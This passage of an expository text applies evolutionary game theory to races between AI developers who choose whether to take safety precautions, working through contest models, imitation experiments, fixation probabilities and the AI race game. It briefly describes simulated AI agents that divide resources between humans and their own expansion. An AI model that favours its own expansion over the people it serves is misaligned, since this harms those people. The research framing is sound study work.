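When every tree is 30 metres tall, each collects 100 units of light and uses 90 on its trunk, which leaves 10. If they were all 15 metres tall, each would keep 77.5. Selection stops favouring taller trees when another metre no longer benefits the tree that grows it, long after extra height has stopped benefiting the forest as a whole.

The trees would be better off if height took more resources to grow. If the amount needed to reach height h doubled to 0.2h² units, growth would stop at 15 metres and each tree would keep 55 units. A similar change would not help the players in the basic Tullock contest, where each unit of effort costs the same as the last. Doubling that cost would halve the stable effort and leave total spending equal to the prize. A regulator would have to cap effort or shrink the prize to save the players money.

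Escalation stops in the forest because each metre of height uses more light than the one before, and in the contest because each unit of effort wins a smaller share of the prize as total effort rises. If neither happens, nothing stops it. Suppose that every metre of height uses 4 units of light and each metre above the neighbours gains 6. A taller tree then always has the advantage. At 25 metres the trees use all their light on their trunks, and selection still favours growing taller, which can drive the population extinct.

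Competitors may also react to how far ahead or behind they are. *A Toy Model of the Rat Race* (ben-Avraham, Majumdar and Redner) shows that a race between two such competitors can stall even if they give up nothing to advance. In the model, the leader advances by a random amount up to the size of its lead, and the follower by a random amount up to m times that lead. In a typical run, the leader pulls away if m is below about 0.6. If m is between about 0.6 and 3.4, the gap shrinks to nothing and both stop, because their advances shrink with it. If m is above about 3.4, the follower often jumps past the leader, so the lead changes often and the race accelerates. Whether a race escalates can therefore depend as much on how strongly competitors respond to a gap as on the prize.

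### Contests and imitation in the laboratory

People in laboratory contests usually spend more than the Nash level, partly because they have information about their rivals. In a series of 60 contests without a random winner, players who saw only their own results learned to spend close to the Nash level, while those who also saw their rivals' spending and earnings settled about 20 per cent above it.

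Overconfidence can also cause overspending. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that players who overestimate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth. Slight overconfidence raises spending, but overconfidence that is high relative to the number of players lowers it. High spending alone is therefore weak evidence that players are trying to beat their rivals.

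Experiments that change what players know are more informative. In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1998), groups of four students ran competing companies for 40 rounds. Total output would be 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium, and the profit on each unit would fall to zero at 99. Groups that knew only their rivals' total output produced 82.6 on average over the last 20 rounds. Groups that also saw each rival's output and profit produced 91.6, which cut the profit on each unit from about 16 to 7. But when the companies competed by setting prices for slightly different products, the extra information made no significant difference.

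Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, tested imitation more directly. They did not tell players how output affected profit, but showed them everyone's choices and earnings after each of 60 rounds. Output per player averaged 34.1, compared with 30 at the Nash level and 40 at the point where profits fall to zero. Profits were about 40 per cent below the Nash level. In a second version, one player in each group of three received a fixed bonus. In theory this should disrupt imitation, because the others may copy a player who earns more only because of the bonus. Simulations predicted that profits would be more than a third higher, but the players competed just as hard as before.

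These experiments ended too early to show that competitors who watch each other closely are bound to escalate. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) used four-second rounds so that groups of two or three could play 1,200 of them, in three blocks of 400 with new partners for each block. The price in the market was 120 divided by total output, so the players' combined revenue was always 120, split in proportion to output. Each unit cost 10 to produce. Mathematically, this is Tullock's contest with a prize of 120. The table shows how much of that prize would have been spent if every player had chosen the median output.

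| Group size | Nash level | First 50 rounds | Last 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 50% | 76% | 5% |
| Three players | 67% | 87% | 52% |

In the first 50 rounds, players tended to copy whoever had produced most. Later they moved towards the average output of the others, regardless of what that output had earned. A player who raised output then soon lost the advantage because the others followed, while a player who cut output could lead the others down. Players could cooperate in this way without understanding the game, and very few worked out which choice would earn them most against a given rival. But the cooperation depended on meeting the same rivals hundreds of times and seeing every move immediately. It also broke down in the final rounds of a block, when there was little time to respond.

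Real markets can change in the same direction. Huck and colleagues report that concrete prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent when the Danish competition authority published what individual companies charged, hoping to increase competition. Seeing what rivals do can help companies hold back together as well as outdo each other.

None of these experiments removed players who fell behind. In a selection model, a player who cuts spending first may disappear before the others follow. Yet some laboratory evidence suggests that players in contests compete less fiercely and earn more when poor results can eliminate them. The effect of elimination probably depends on what survival requires. If a company survives by earning enough to cover its costs, ruinous spending threatens its own survival as well as its rivals'. If survival depends on rank, a company can benefit from harming its rivals even when doing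 so lowers its own earnings.

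## Chance in small populations

The replicator equation leaves out chance because it assumes a very large population. But only a few companies and states compete to build the most capable AI systems, and in a group of five, one competitor's poor choice of strategy changes that strategy's share by 20 percentage points. Most evolutionary models of AI races therefore use a finite population, often of 100 developers, in which a worse strategy sometimes spreads by luck.

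### Copying with errors

These populations change one player at a time:

1. Pick two players at random, a learner and a role model.
2. Compare the average payoffs they earn against the rest of the population.
3. Let the learner copy the role model's strategy with a probability that rises with the role model's lead.
4. Occasionally, let a player ignore everyone else and pick a strategy at random. Modellers call this mutation, though for a company it might mean new management or a deliberate experiment.

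For the third step, most AI race models use the Fermi rule. If d is the role model's payoff minus the learner's, the learner copies with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

The selection intensity β sets how much payoffs matter compared with chance. At β = 0, a learner copies a role model with probability 0.5, whatever their payoffs. At β = 0.1, it copies a role model that earns 1 more with probability 0.525, and one that earns 1 less with probability 0.475. At β = 1, it copies the one that earns 1 more with probability 0.73. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) took the formula for these probabilities from statistical physics, where β is the inverse of temperature.

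*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, and *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* all use this rule. In the third paper, developers are connected in a network and copy only their neighbours.

A value of β means little without the payoffs it goes with. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. Adding a constant to every payoff has no effect.

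As the population grows, the effect of chance shrinks. Traulsen and colleagues show that in the limit the share of cooperators, x, follows:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(f_C − f_D)/2]

For small β, this is the replicator equation with its rate of change multiplied by β/2. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, cooperators take about 131 units of time to fall from 99 to 1 per cent, instead of 6.55. One unit is now the time each player takes, on average, to make one comparison.

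### The probability of taking over

Without mutation, everyone in a finite population eventually plays the same strategy, because nobody can copy a strategy that has disappeared. The fixation probability is the chance that one newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population.

Traulsen and Hauert derive it by looking one step ahead. Suppose that j of the N players use the newcomer's strategy, A, and that A will eventually take over with probability φ_j. In the next step, the number of A-players rises by one with probability T⁺, falls by one with probability T⁻, or stays the same. The chance of success now must equal the average of the chances after that step, which gives:

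T⁺ (φ_(j+1) − φ_j) = T⁻ (φ_j − φ_(j−1))

Each extra A-player therefore adds γ_j = T⁻/T⁺ times as much to the chance of success as the one before. All these additions must sum to 1, because the chance is 0 with no A-players and 1 with N of them. Solving for the first addition gives the fixation probability, ρ:

ρ = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1))

Under the Fermi rule, γ_j = e^(−β(f_A − f_B)), where f_A − f_B is the newcomer strategy's lead when j players use it. If that lead is the same amount d in every mix, the sum is a geometric series and the formula shortens to:

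ρ = (1 − e^(−βd)) / (1 − e^(−βdN))

The table uses β = 0.1 and a payoff difference of 1. The last column gives 1/N, the fixation probability when both strategies earn the same payoff.

| Players | Better strategy takes over | Worse strategy takes over | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.000005 | 0.01 |

Even among 100 players, a better strategy fails nine times out of ten, usually because the first few users happen to drop it before it spreads. A worse strategy almost never succeeds, since it would need a long run of luck. With five players, a short run is enough, so selection has little effect on which strategy wins.

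Something similar happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the defectors' payoff advantage depends on how many players cooperate. With five players and β = 0.1, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.12 and a lone defector with probability 0.31. In an industry that small, the less profitable approach would have a real chance of taking over, whether that meant taking precautions or skipping them.

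Even with few developers, luck can matter little if the payoff gaps are large. In one setting in *To regulate or not*, where the winner's prize is worth 100 per development step, a developer that always skips precautions earns 9.5 more than a careful one against a careful rival, and 28.8 more against a careless rival. With these payoffs, the model's β of 0.1 and only five developers, a lone careless developer would take over with probability 0.89 and a lone careful one with probability 0.000008. Whether chance matters among real developers therefore depends on how strongly they respond to differences in success, which can't be inferred from the number of companies.

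### Long-run shares of time

With mutation, no uniform state lasts for ever, so modellers calculate how much time the population spends in each state. An exact calculation must track every possible mix of strategies, and 100 players with four strategies have 176,851 possible mixes. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) describes this calculation as infeasible for many games of interest.

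The usual shortcut is the small-mutation limit, in which mutations are so rare that each mutant strategy takes over or vanishes before the next one appears. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that the population then spends almost all its time in uniform states, where everyone plays the same strategy. The model therefore needs to track only four states instead of 176,851 mixes. The probability of moving from one state to another is the probability that a mutant with the second state's strategy appears, multiplied by that strategy's fixation probability.

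The stationary distribution of this process gives the long-run share of time spent in each uniform state. With two strategies and equal mutation rates, the calculation is short. If a lone A-player takes over a population of B-players with probability ρ_A, and a lone B-player takes over a population of A-players with probability ρ_B, then:

share of time when everyone uses A = ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B)

With a constant payoff advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, a population of 100 players all use the better strategy 99.995 per cent of the time, but a population of five does so only 60 per cent of the time. In the five-player Prisoner's Dilemma above, the players all defect 72 per cent of the time and all cooperate the other 28 per cent.

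### Why risk dominance decides

In a Stag Hunt, mutation and luck occasionally carry a finite population across the threshold between its two stable states, so the starting shares stop mattering in the long run. Under the Fermi rule, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is:

ρ_A/ρ_B = e^(β × the sum of f_A − f_B over every mix from 1 to N − 1 A-players)

This sum counts every mix once because a takeover must pass through all of them. Since f_A − f_B changes linearly with the share of players using A, its average over all mixes in a large population equals its value in an even mix. The population therefore spends more time with the strategy that earns more against an even mix, which is the risk-dominant one. Traulsen and Hauert show that this holds at any intensity of selection under the Fermi rule.

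In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a shared stag is worth 5 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. Among 100 players with β = 0.1, a lone hare hunter takes over with a probability of about 0.0006, and a lone stag hunter with a probability of about 0.000003. Both probabilities are far below the 0.01 expected from pure chance, but the hare hunter's is about 200 times the stag hunter's, so the population spends 99.5 per cent of its time hunting hare, even though everyone would be better off hunting stag. The players' payoffs in each state affect this share only through the takeover probabilities.

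Under weak selection in a large population, a new strategy in a game of this kind is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone if it starts to earn more than the existing strategy before it reaches a third of the population. This is because, over the course of an invasion, an invader meets its own type about a third of the time.

Risk dominance predicts the outcome less reliably in a small population. Players never meet themselves, so stag hunters make up a slightly smaller share of a stag hunter's possible partners than of the whole population. Suppose the stag were worth 13 instead of 10, so that each of two hunters got 6.5. Stag would then be risk-dominant, earning 3.25 on average against an even mix, compared with 3 for hare. But in a population of fewer than 14 players, hare would still prevail more of the time. This effect is related to the spite that raised spending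 in small contests.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses the same distinction between resisting rare invaders and lasting in the long run. It models AI agents that grow hops and barley, trade to make beer, and divide the beer between humans and their own expansion. Agents that give beer to humans expand more slowly. Some of them also refuse to trade with anyone who does not follow the same rule. This strategy resists rare invaders in a very large population, but it does not last in a finite population with continuing mutation. Once these agents are in the minority, they keep giving beer away while refusing most trades, and selfish agents win from a wider range of starting shares. A pragmatic version, which shares beer and excludes others only when its followers are a large enough majority, is stable even with continuing mutation. In simulations with agents run by a language model,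 this version gave humans more beer, and for longer, than the other rules tested.

### Sensitivity to mutation and population size

The number of players can determine which outcome is most common. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each stable once everyone uses it. Their example uses a different copying process, in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs. With 10 players, the population spends 72 per cent of its time in a state where everyone earns 1, and 22 per cent in one where everyone earns 4. With 50 players, the figures are 8 and 92 per cent.

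Differences in how often players experiment can matter just as much. When Fudenberg and Imhof made users of the remaining strategy 100 times less likely to mutate than everyone else, its share of time rose from 6 to 87 per cent among 10 players but stayed below 1 per cent among 50. A model of a small industry therefore needs an estimate of how often careful and careless companies each try something new, but most models assume the rates are equal.

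More frequent mutation can also make the shortcut less accurate. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* finds that if payoffs have no influence, the population stays near its uniform states only when the mutation rate is below 1/(N + 2), which is about 0.14 for five players and 0.01 for 100. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) notes that the shortcut remains valid beyond the strict limit of vanishingly rare mutations. *To regulate or not* uses it "for convenience of numerical computations" and says the analytical results do not depend on it.

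Traulsen and colleagues simulated a Hawk-Dove game with 20 players. From any starting mix with between 25 and 75 per cent cooperators, everyone ended up cooperating in about 15 per cent of runs at β = 0.05 and about 2 per cent at β = 0.1, while defectors took over in the rest. But the time until one side takes over grows exponentially with the population size and with β, so a large population stays mixed almost indefinitely. The small-mutation limit would still treat that population as always uniform, with either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. A model that relies on this limit therefore describes an industry poorly if careful and careless companies can coexist in it.

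In some games, the mutation rate determines whether cooperation is possible. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009) studies a public goods game in which players can punish those who do not contribute. When mutations are rare, cooperation can emerge only if players are free to stay out of the game. At moderate mutation rates, cooperation can be common even when everyone has to take part.

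*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes a similar check for an AI race among 100 players with four strategies. For β above 1, the results barely change over a wide range of mutation rates. However, the values that best fit human play, β = 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05, lie outside this region. One strategy comes to dominate as β rises, and all four approach equal shares as mutation becomes very frequent.

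### Neither a forecast nor a date

A long-run share averages over an endless history in which the population leaves and returns to every state many times, but a particular AI technology may be developed only once. Suppose 100 developers all start with the worse strategy from the table. If a newcomer uses the better strategy, that strategy takes over with probability 0.095, so after ten such newcomers, one at a time, there is still a 37 per cent chance that everyone is using the worse one. In the stationary distribution, the same population uses the better strategy 99.995 per cent of the time.

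*Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (Black, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) examines how long a population takes to approach its stationary distribution. That time depends on how often mutants appear, and in the small-mutation limit they become arbitrarily rare. In a group of five with no payoff differences, a newcomer's strategy that takes over the group does so after an average of 40 draws of a learner and a role model, though the number varies widely. That average is a little over three years at one draw a month, or 40 years at one draw a year.

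## The AI race game

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts built the AI race game in *To regulate or not*, and several later models extend it. Two developers compete to be first to dominate some field through AI. In every round, each developer either takes precautions (SAFE) or skips them (UNSAFE). Skipping them is cheaper and faster but can end in an accident. Whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how fast, how risky and how long it is.

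### The rules

The table gives the game's parameters and the values used in most of the paper's calculations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Steps needed to win the race | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Market income that the developers share in each round | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| s | Speed advantage: steps UNSAFE makes for each SAFE step | 1.5 |
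| p_r | Setback probability for a developer that always plays UNSAFE | varies |
| p_fo | Chance per round that unsafe development is found out | varies |

The developers divide the market income b in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes the whole prize, and if they finish together, they split it.

Unsafe development carries two risks. The first is that others discover it, in which case nobody uses the developer's product and the developer earns nothing in that round. The second is a setback, in which the developer loses everything it has earned while the rival keeps its own earnings. The probability of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer played UNSAFE, so it is p_r/2 for a developer that did so half the time.

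The paper compares three strategies. "Always safe" and "always unsafe" never change their behaviour. "Conditionally safe" plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. A population of 100 developers races in pairs, and developers copy each other's strategies under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1.

### From one round to a whole race

In a single round without detection or setbacks, the payoffs to the developer choosing the row are:

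| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | 2.4 | 2 |

Two careful developers split the market equally and each pay 1 for precautions, which leaves each with 2 − 1 = 1. A careful developer with a careless rival earns 4/2.5 = 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after paying for precautions, while the rival gets 2.4. Two careless developers get 2 each.

A player earns more by choosing UNSAFE, whatever the rival does, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But here both players also earn more when both choose UNSAFE than when both choose SAFE, because precautions cost money and bring in no extra customers. Without monitoring, therefore, only setbacks can create a dilemma.

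Developers compare their average payoff per round over the whole race. Two careful developers finish after W rounds and share the prize, which adds B/(2W) to each one's payoff per round. A careless developer needs only W/s rounds. It earns sB/W per round from the prize if it beats a careful rival, and sB/(2W) if it ties with a careless one. Multiplying its payoffs by 1 − p_r accounts for setbacks. In a short race of 100 steps with p_r = 0.6, the payoffs are:

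| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | 61 | 30.8 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone gets 51 if all are careful but only 30.8 if all are careless.

### Three zones in a short race

When the race is short, the prize is worth far more per round than the market income, so the market income hardly affects the comparison. Dropping it leaves four payoffs, which are simplest in units of B/W. Let k = (1 − p_r)s, the speed advantage after allowing for setbacks:

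| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | k | k/2 |

All-safe pays more than all-unsafe if 1/2 > k/2, which means that k is below 1:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Selection favours safe developers over careless ones if safe is risk-dominant, earning more against an even mix of both. This requires 1/2 + 0 > k + k/2, so k must be below 1/3:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

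The two thresholds divide short races into three zones:

| Zone | p_r when s = 1.5 | What pays developers most as a group | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | Everyone unsafe | Unsafe |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | Everyone safe | Unsafe |
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | Everyone safe | Safe |

*To regulate or not* recommends regulating unsafe development only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, regulation would change nothing, and in the innovation zone it would destroy the gains from speed. To apply this advice, a regulator would need to know p_r and s, but *Evolutionary game theory* points out that the data for estimating risk and gain usually don't exist while a technology is young.

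The dilemma zone is widest when cutting corners saves almost no time. Its width is 2/(3s), so at a speed advantage of 1 per cent it stretches from a p_r of 0.01 to 0.67. Any lead wins the entire prize, so a tiny speed advantage is enough to reward cutting corners, even though the group gains almost nothing from the extra speed.

The innovation zone also depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two careless developers share the same prize as two careful ones but finish in two-thirds of the time. If developers compared total winnings instead, all-safe would have the higher total payoff at any positive setback probability, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 0.67. Counting payoffs per round makes sense if the winner can go straight on to another race or if earlier products bring earlier benefits, but it makes less sense for a race that happens once.

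### The short race as a replicator equation

The paper analyses a finite population, but its payoffs can also go into the replicator equation. The following results are a derivation from those payoffs, again leaving out the market income. Let x be the share of careful developers. In units of B/W, a careful developer earns x/2 on average and a careless one earns k(1 + x)/2, so:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (B/2W) × [x(1 − k) − k]

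If nearly everyone is careless, x is close to zero and the bracket is close to −k. An all-unsafe population is therefore stable at every setback probability below 1. An all-safe population is stable too if k is below 1/2, which means p_r > 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 when s = 1.5. The outcome then depends on the starting shares, and careful developers increase only if their share is above:

x* = k/(1 − k)

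At p_r = 0.7, careful developers must start with more than 82 per cent of the population. At 0.9, 18 per cent is enough.

The dilemma zone therefore contains two games. With s = 1.5, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when p_r is between 0.33 and 0.67, and a Stag Hunt when it is between 0.67 and 0.78. The Prisoner's Dilemma takes up three-quarters of the zone at any speed advantage, so a temporary subsidy for precautions could have a lasting effect only in the remaining quarter, where the race is a Stag Hunt.

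The compliance zone is also a Stag Hunt, so developers may not comply there, despite its name. At p_r = 0.9, an industry that starts with 10 per cent careful developers ends up all careless under the replicator equation. Chance can reverse this in a finite population, but with 100 careless developers, 100 steps and no monitoring, a lone careful newcomer's strategy spreads to the whole population only about once in 6,600 attempts.

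The threshold of 0.78 also assumes a large population. When five developers race in pairs, careful ones have the better chance of taking over only if p_r is above about 0.85. The threshold is higher because of the same spite effect that raises spending in small contests.

### The value of a single unsafe step

Conditionally safe developers do no better than always-safe ones in a short race. Against a careless rival, they play SAFE once, fall half a step behind and then match the rival's speed until the end, so the rival finishes first and takes the whole prize.

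The same rule creates an opportunity that none of the three strategies can use. A developer that played UNSAFE in the first round and then copied its rival would stay half a step ahead of an always-safe rival for the rest of the race and win the entire prize. Because it took only one unsafe step, its setback probability would be only about 0.9 per cent in a race of 100 steps with p_r = 0.9. Always-safe developers would therefore lose to this strategy even in the compliance zone.

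Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, acknowledges that the early models cover only the extremes of safe and unsafe development, but expects that adding conditional or mixed strategies would make little or no difference in short races. The half-step lead is a reason to doubt this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* later added the strategy that starts with UNSAFE to a model of a related game, in which only developers that win or tie can suffer a setback. According to a reconstruction of that model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), always unsafe is the most common strategy when the maximum setback probability is 0.1, the strategy that starts with UNSAFE is most common at 0.6, and conditionally safe is most common at 0.9. A willingness to retaliate can therefore protect careful developers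 when setbacks are very likely, but at intermediate risk, starting with UNSAFE is more successful.

### More than two developers

With N developers in the same race, a single careless one is enough to deprive all the careful ones of the prize. The supplement to *To regulate or not* shows that the point at which all-safe pays more stays at 1 − 1/s, because extra developers divide the prize further whether they are careful or careless. But safe developers are now more likely than careless ones to take over only if:

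p_r > 1 − 1/[sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)]

The sum in the brackets comes from adding a careless developer's share of the prize over every possible group, from one where it is the only careless member to one where all N are careless.

The supplement does not calculate when an all-safe population is stable, but its payoffs give the answer directly. In an all-safe race, each developer gets 1/N of the prize. A lone careless developer would get all of it, at s times the rate, if it avoided a setback. All-safe is stable if 1/N > (1 − p_r)s, or p_r > 1 − 1/(Ns). For s = 1.5:

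| Developers in each race | All-safe pays more | All-safe is stable | Safe more likely to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 0.33 | Above 0.67 | Above 0.78 |
| 3 | Above 0.33 | Above 0.78 | Above 0.88 |
| 5 | Above 0.33 | Above 0.87 | Above 0.94 |
| 10 | Above 0.33 | Above 0.93 | Above 0.98 |

As N grows, the compliance zone shrinks towards nothing, and most of the lost ground becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The share of careful developers needed at the start rises steeply as well. Under the replicator equation, careful developers increase only if x^(N−1) is greater than k(1 + x + … + x^(N−1)), which gives these starting shares:

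| p_r | Two developers per race | Five developers per race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 43% | Safe always declines |
| 0.9 | 18% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 40% |

These figures still assume a large population that forms many separate groups. Careful developers can win the prize when their group has no careless ones, and others then copy them. If the same five companies make up the whole population and all compete in one race, the careful ones never win the prize while any company is careless. Even at p_r = 0.99, a careless company earns more on average in a short race because it occasionally wins. The case that most resembles competition between a few leading AI companies is therefore the least favourable to safe development.

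### Long races

When the prize is a million steps away, it adds only 0.01 per round, so market income decides the outcome. Speed no longer affects whether developers earn more when all are safe or when all are unsafe, because they split the same income however fast they go. The cost of precautions, the setback probability and monitoring matter instead.

The table uses the paper's formulas with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. It shows how high p_r must be for all-safe to have the higher payoff, and for each of the two safe strategies to be risk-dominant against always unsafe.

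| Detection probability | All-safe pays more | Conditionally safe is favoured | Always safe is favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0.50 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.64 |
| 0.25 | Above 0.47 | Above 0.23 | Above 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Above 0.33 | Above 0.17 | At any p_r |

Conditionally safe developers do well here because falling behind in the first round barely lowers their payoff. Without monitoring, selection favours them over careless developers once p_r exceeds 0.25, even though developers would earn more if all were careless whenever p_r is below 0.5. At p_r = 0.4, for example, each developer would earn 1.2 per round if all were careless and 1 if all were careful. *To regulate or not* concludes that the dilemma is reversed in long races, so a regulator may need to encourage risk-taking or monitor less.

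Without monitoring, this conclusion depends on an inconsistency in the payoff table. A conditionally safe developer with a careless rival plays UNSAFE in every round but the first, so under the game's rules it should face almost the full setback probability, p_r, but the payoff table gives it no risk of a setback. At p_r = 0.4, it earns 2 per round while its rival earns 1.2 for practically the same behaviour. If both faced the same risk, selection would favour conditionally safe developers only when p_r is above 0.5. That is exactly where payoffs become higher if everyone plays safe, so the reason to encourage risk-taking would disappear. Always-safe developers would still lose to careless ones at p_r between 0.5 and 0.64, even though payoffs there are higher if everyone plays safe.

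Part of the paper's case still holds with monitoring. At a detection probability of 0.5, always-safe developers have the advantage at any setback probability (p_r), but when p_r is below 0.33, developers earn more if all are unsafe than if all are safe. Careful developers benefit when a careless rival is found out, because its customers move to them. A careful developer earns an average of 1.8 per round against a careless rival, compared with 1 against another careful developer.

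This can also allow both types to coexist. With a detection probability of 0.5 and p_r = 0.1, the long-race payoffs form a Hawk-Dove game, and the replicator equation leads to a population of about 85 per cent always-safe and 15 per cent always-unsafe developers. The paper's calculation cannot show such a mixture because it uses the small-mutation limit.

If a developer that is caught loses its income for much of the remaining race, any chance of detection has the same effect as certain detection if the race is long enough. In a short race, even this penalty changes little, because it doesn't reduce the prize.

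### Whose losses count

The compliance zone exists only because setbacks hurt the developers that cause them. If an accident harmed outsiders but left the developer's earnings intact, the factor 1 − p_r would drop out of its payoffs, and carelessness would win a short race at every p_r. Making developers pay for such accidents would restore some of the private loss the model assumes. If a setback also took part of the rival's earnings, the short-race thresholds would not change, because a careful developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings to lose.

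The innovation zone depends on counting only the developers' own payoffs as welfare. Suppose that each setback also costs outsiders h times what a careful developer wins in a race. In a short race, all-safe would then be better for developers and outsiders together if:

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)

With s = 1.5 and h = 10, the innovation zone ends at a setback probability of 0.03 instead of 0.33. Selection still favours carelessness up to 0.78, so almost the whole innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone. Outsiders could also gain from faster development, for example if a medical product arrived earlier, which would raise the boundary. The paper's advice against regulating low-risk races therefore needs an estimate of both effects.

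Counting only developers' payoffs gives even stranger results in long races with many developers. With b = 6, c = 1 and no monitoring, two developers each get a higher payoff from all-unsafe than from all-safe until p_r reaches 0.33. For five developers, the limit is 0.83. The limit rises even though the technology is no safer, because five companies pay for precautions instead of two while sharing a market of the same size. The calculation also omits any benefit of those precautions to customers.

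The finding that all-unsafe is always stable also depends on the assumption that when a careless winner suffers a setback, its prize disappears and the careful developer behind it still gets nothing. If a surviving rival inherited the prize instead, then with s = 1.5, a careful developer among careless ones would earn more than they do once p_r exceeded about 0.54. Above 0.67, careful developers would take over a population that races in pairs, whatever their starting share. Waiting for a reckless rival to fail can be a good strategy, but only if the failure doesn't destroy the market or turn the public against the whole technology.

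### An earlier model without evolution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which preceded the AI race game, models a race between n teams that choose their precautions rationally. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus q builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

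Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth qe. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when qe/μ = 1/n, so the Nash equilibrium is:

q = μ/(en)

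If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. When μ is small, the teams' capabilities differ little, so cutting precautions can easily decide the race and the teams take more risk. The table shows the probability of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

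Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when cutting precautions will help. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut them, and a leader that sees a rival close behind lowers its own safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, as in the AI race game. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, more teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

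The main difference from the AI race game is that a disaster leaves every team with 0. Unless enmity is at its maximum of 1, a team would rather see a rival succeed than cause a disaster itself, and when enmity is 0, all teams choose complete safety. Developers in the AI race game have no such preference, because they gain nothing from a rival's safe victory.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by cutting precautions a little at a time in response to each other, but they calculate only the equilibrium itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, classify this model as a static game, in which players decide only once. In their own model, two firms watch each other's progress and can slow down at any time, and a disaster ends the profits of both. When the risk of disaster is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.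 In the short AI race game, by contrast, all-unsafe stays stable at any setback probability below 1.

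## What keeps safe strategies alive

In the models so far, careful developers lose mainly because a careless rival can take the prize from them and keep it. This can be prevented if players meet repeatedly, mostly meet others like themselves, punish each other, make binding pledges, or depend on users and regulators who react to carelessness. Most of these mechanisms work only if someone detects the carelessness and someone accepts a loss to respond to it.

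### Repeated encounters

Suppose that after every round, two players have a probability w of meeting again. Their encounter then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A player using "tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Two such players earn R in every round, or R/(1 − w) in total. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns T once and P from then on. Tit-for-tat therefore resists constant defectors if:

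R/(1 − w) > T + wP/(1 − w)

Multiplying by 1 − w and rearranging gives:

w > (T − R)/(T − P)

With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, tit-for-tat resists constant defection only if w, the probability of another round, exceeds 0.5, which means an average of more than two rounds. A player that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns T and S in turn, so tit-for-tat resists it only if w > (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3.

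Universal defection remains stable because a lone tit-for-tat player loses the first round and never makes up the loss. Repetition therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. When the probability of another round (w) is 0.6, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than half the population already uses it. When w is 0.9, 6 per cent is enough.

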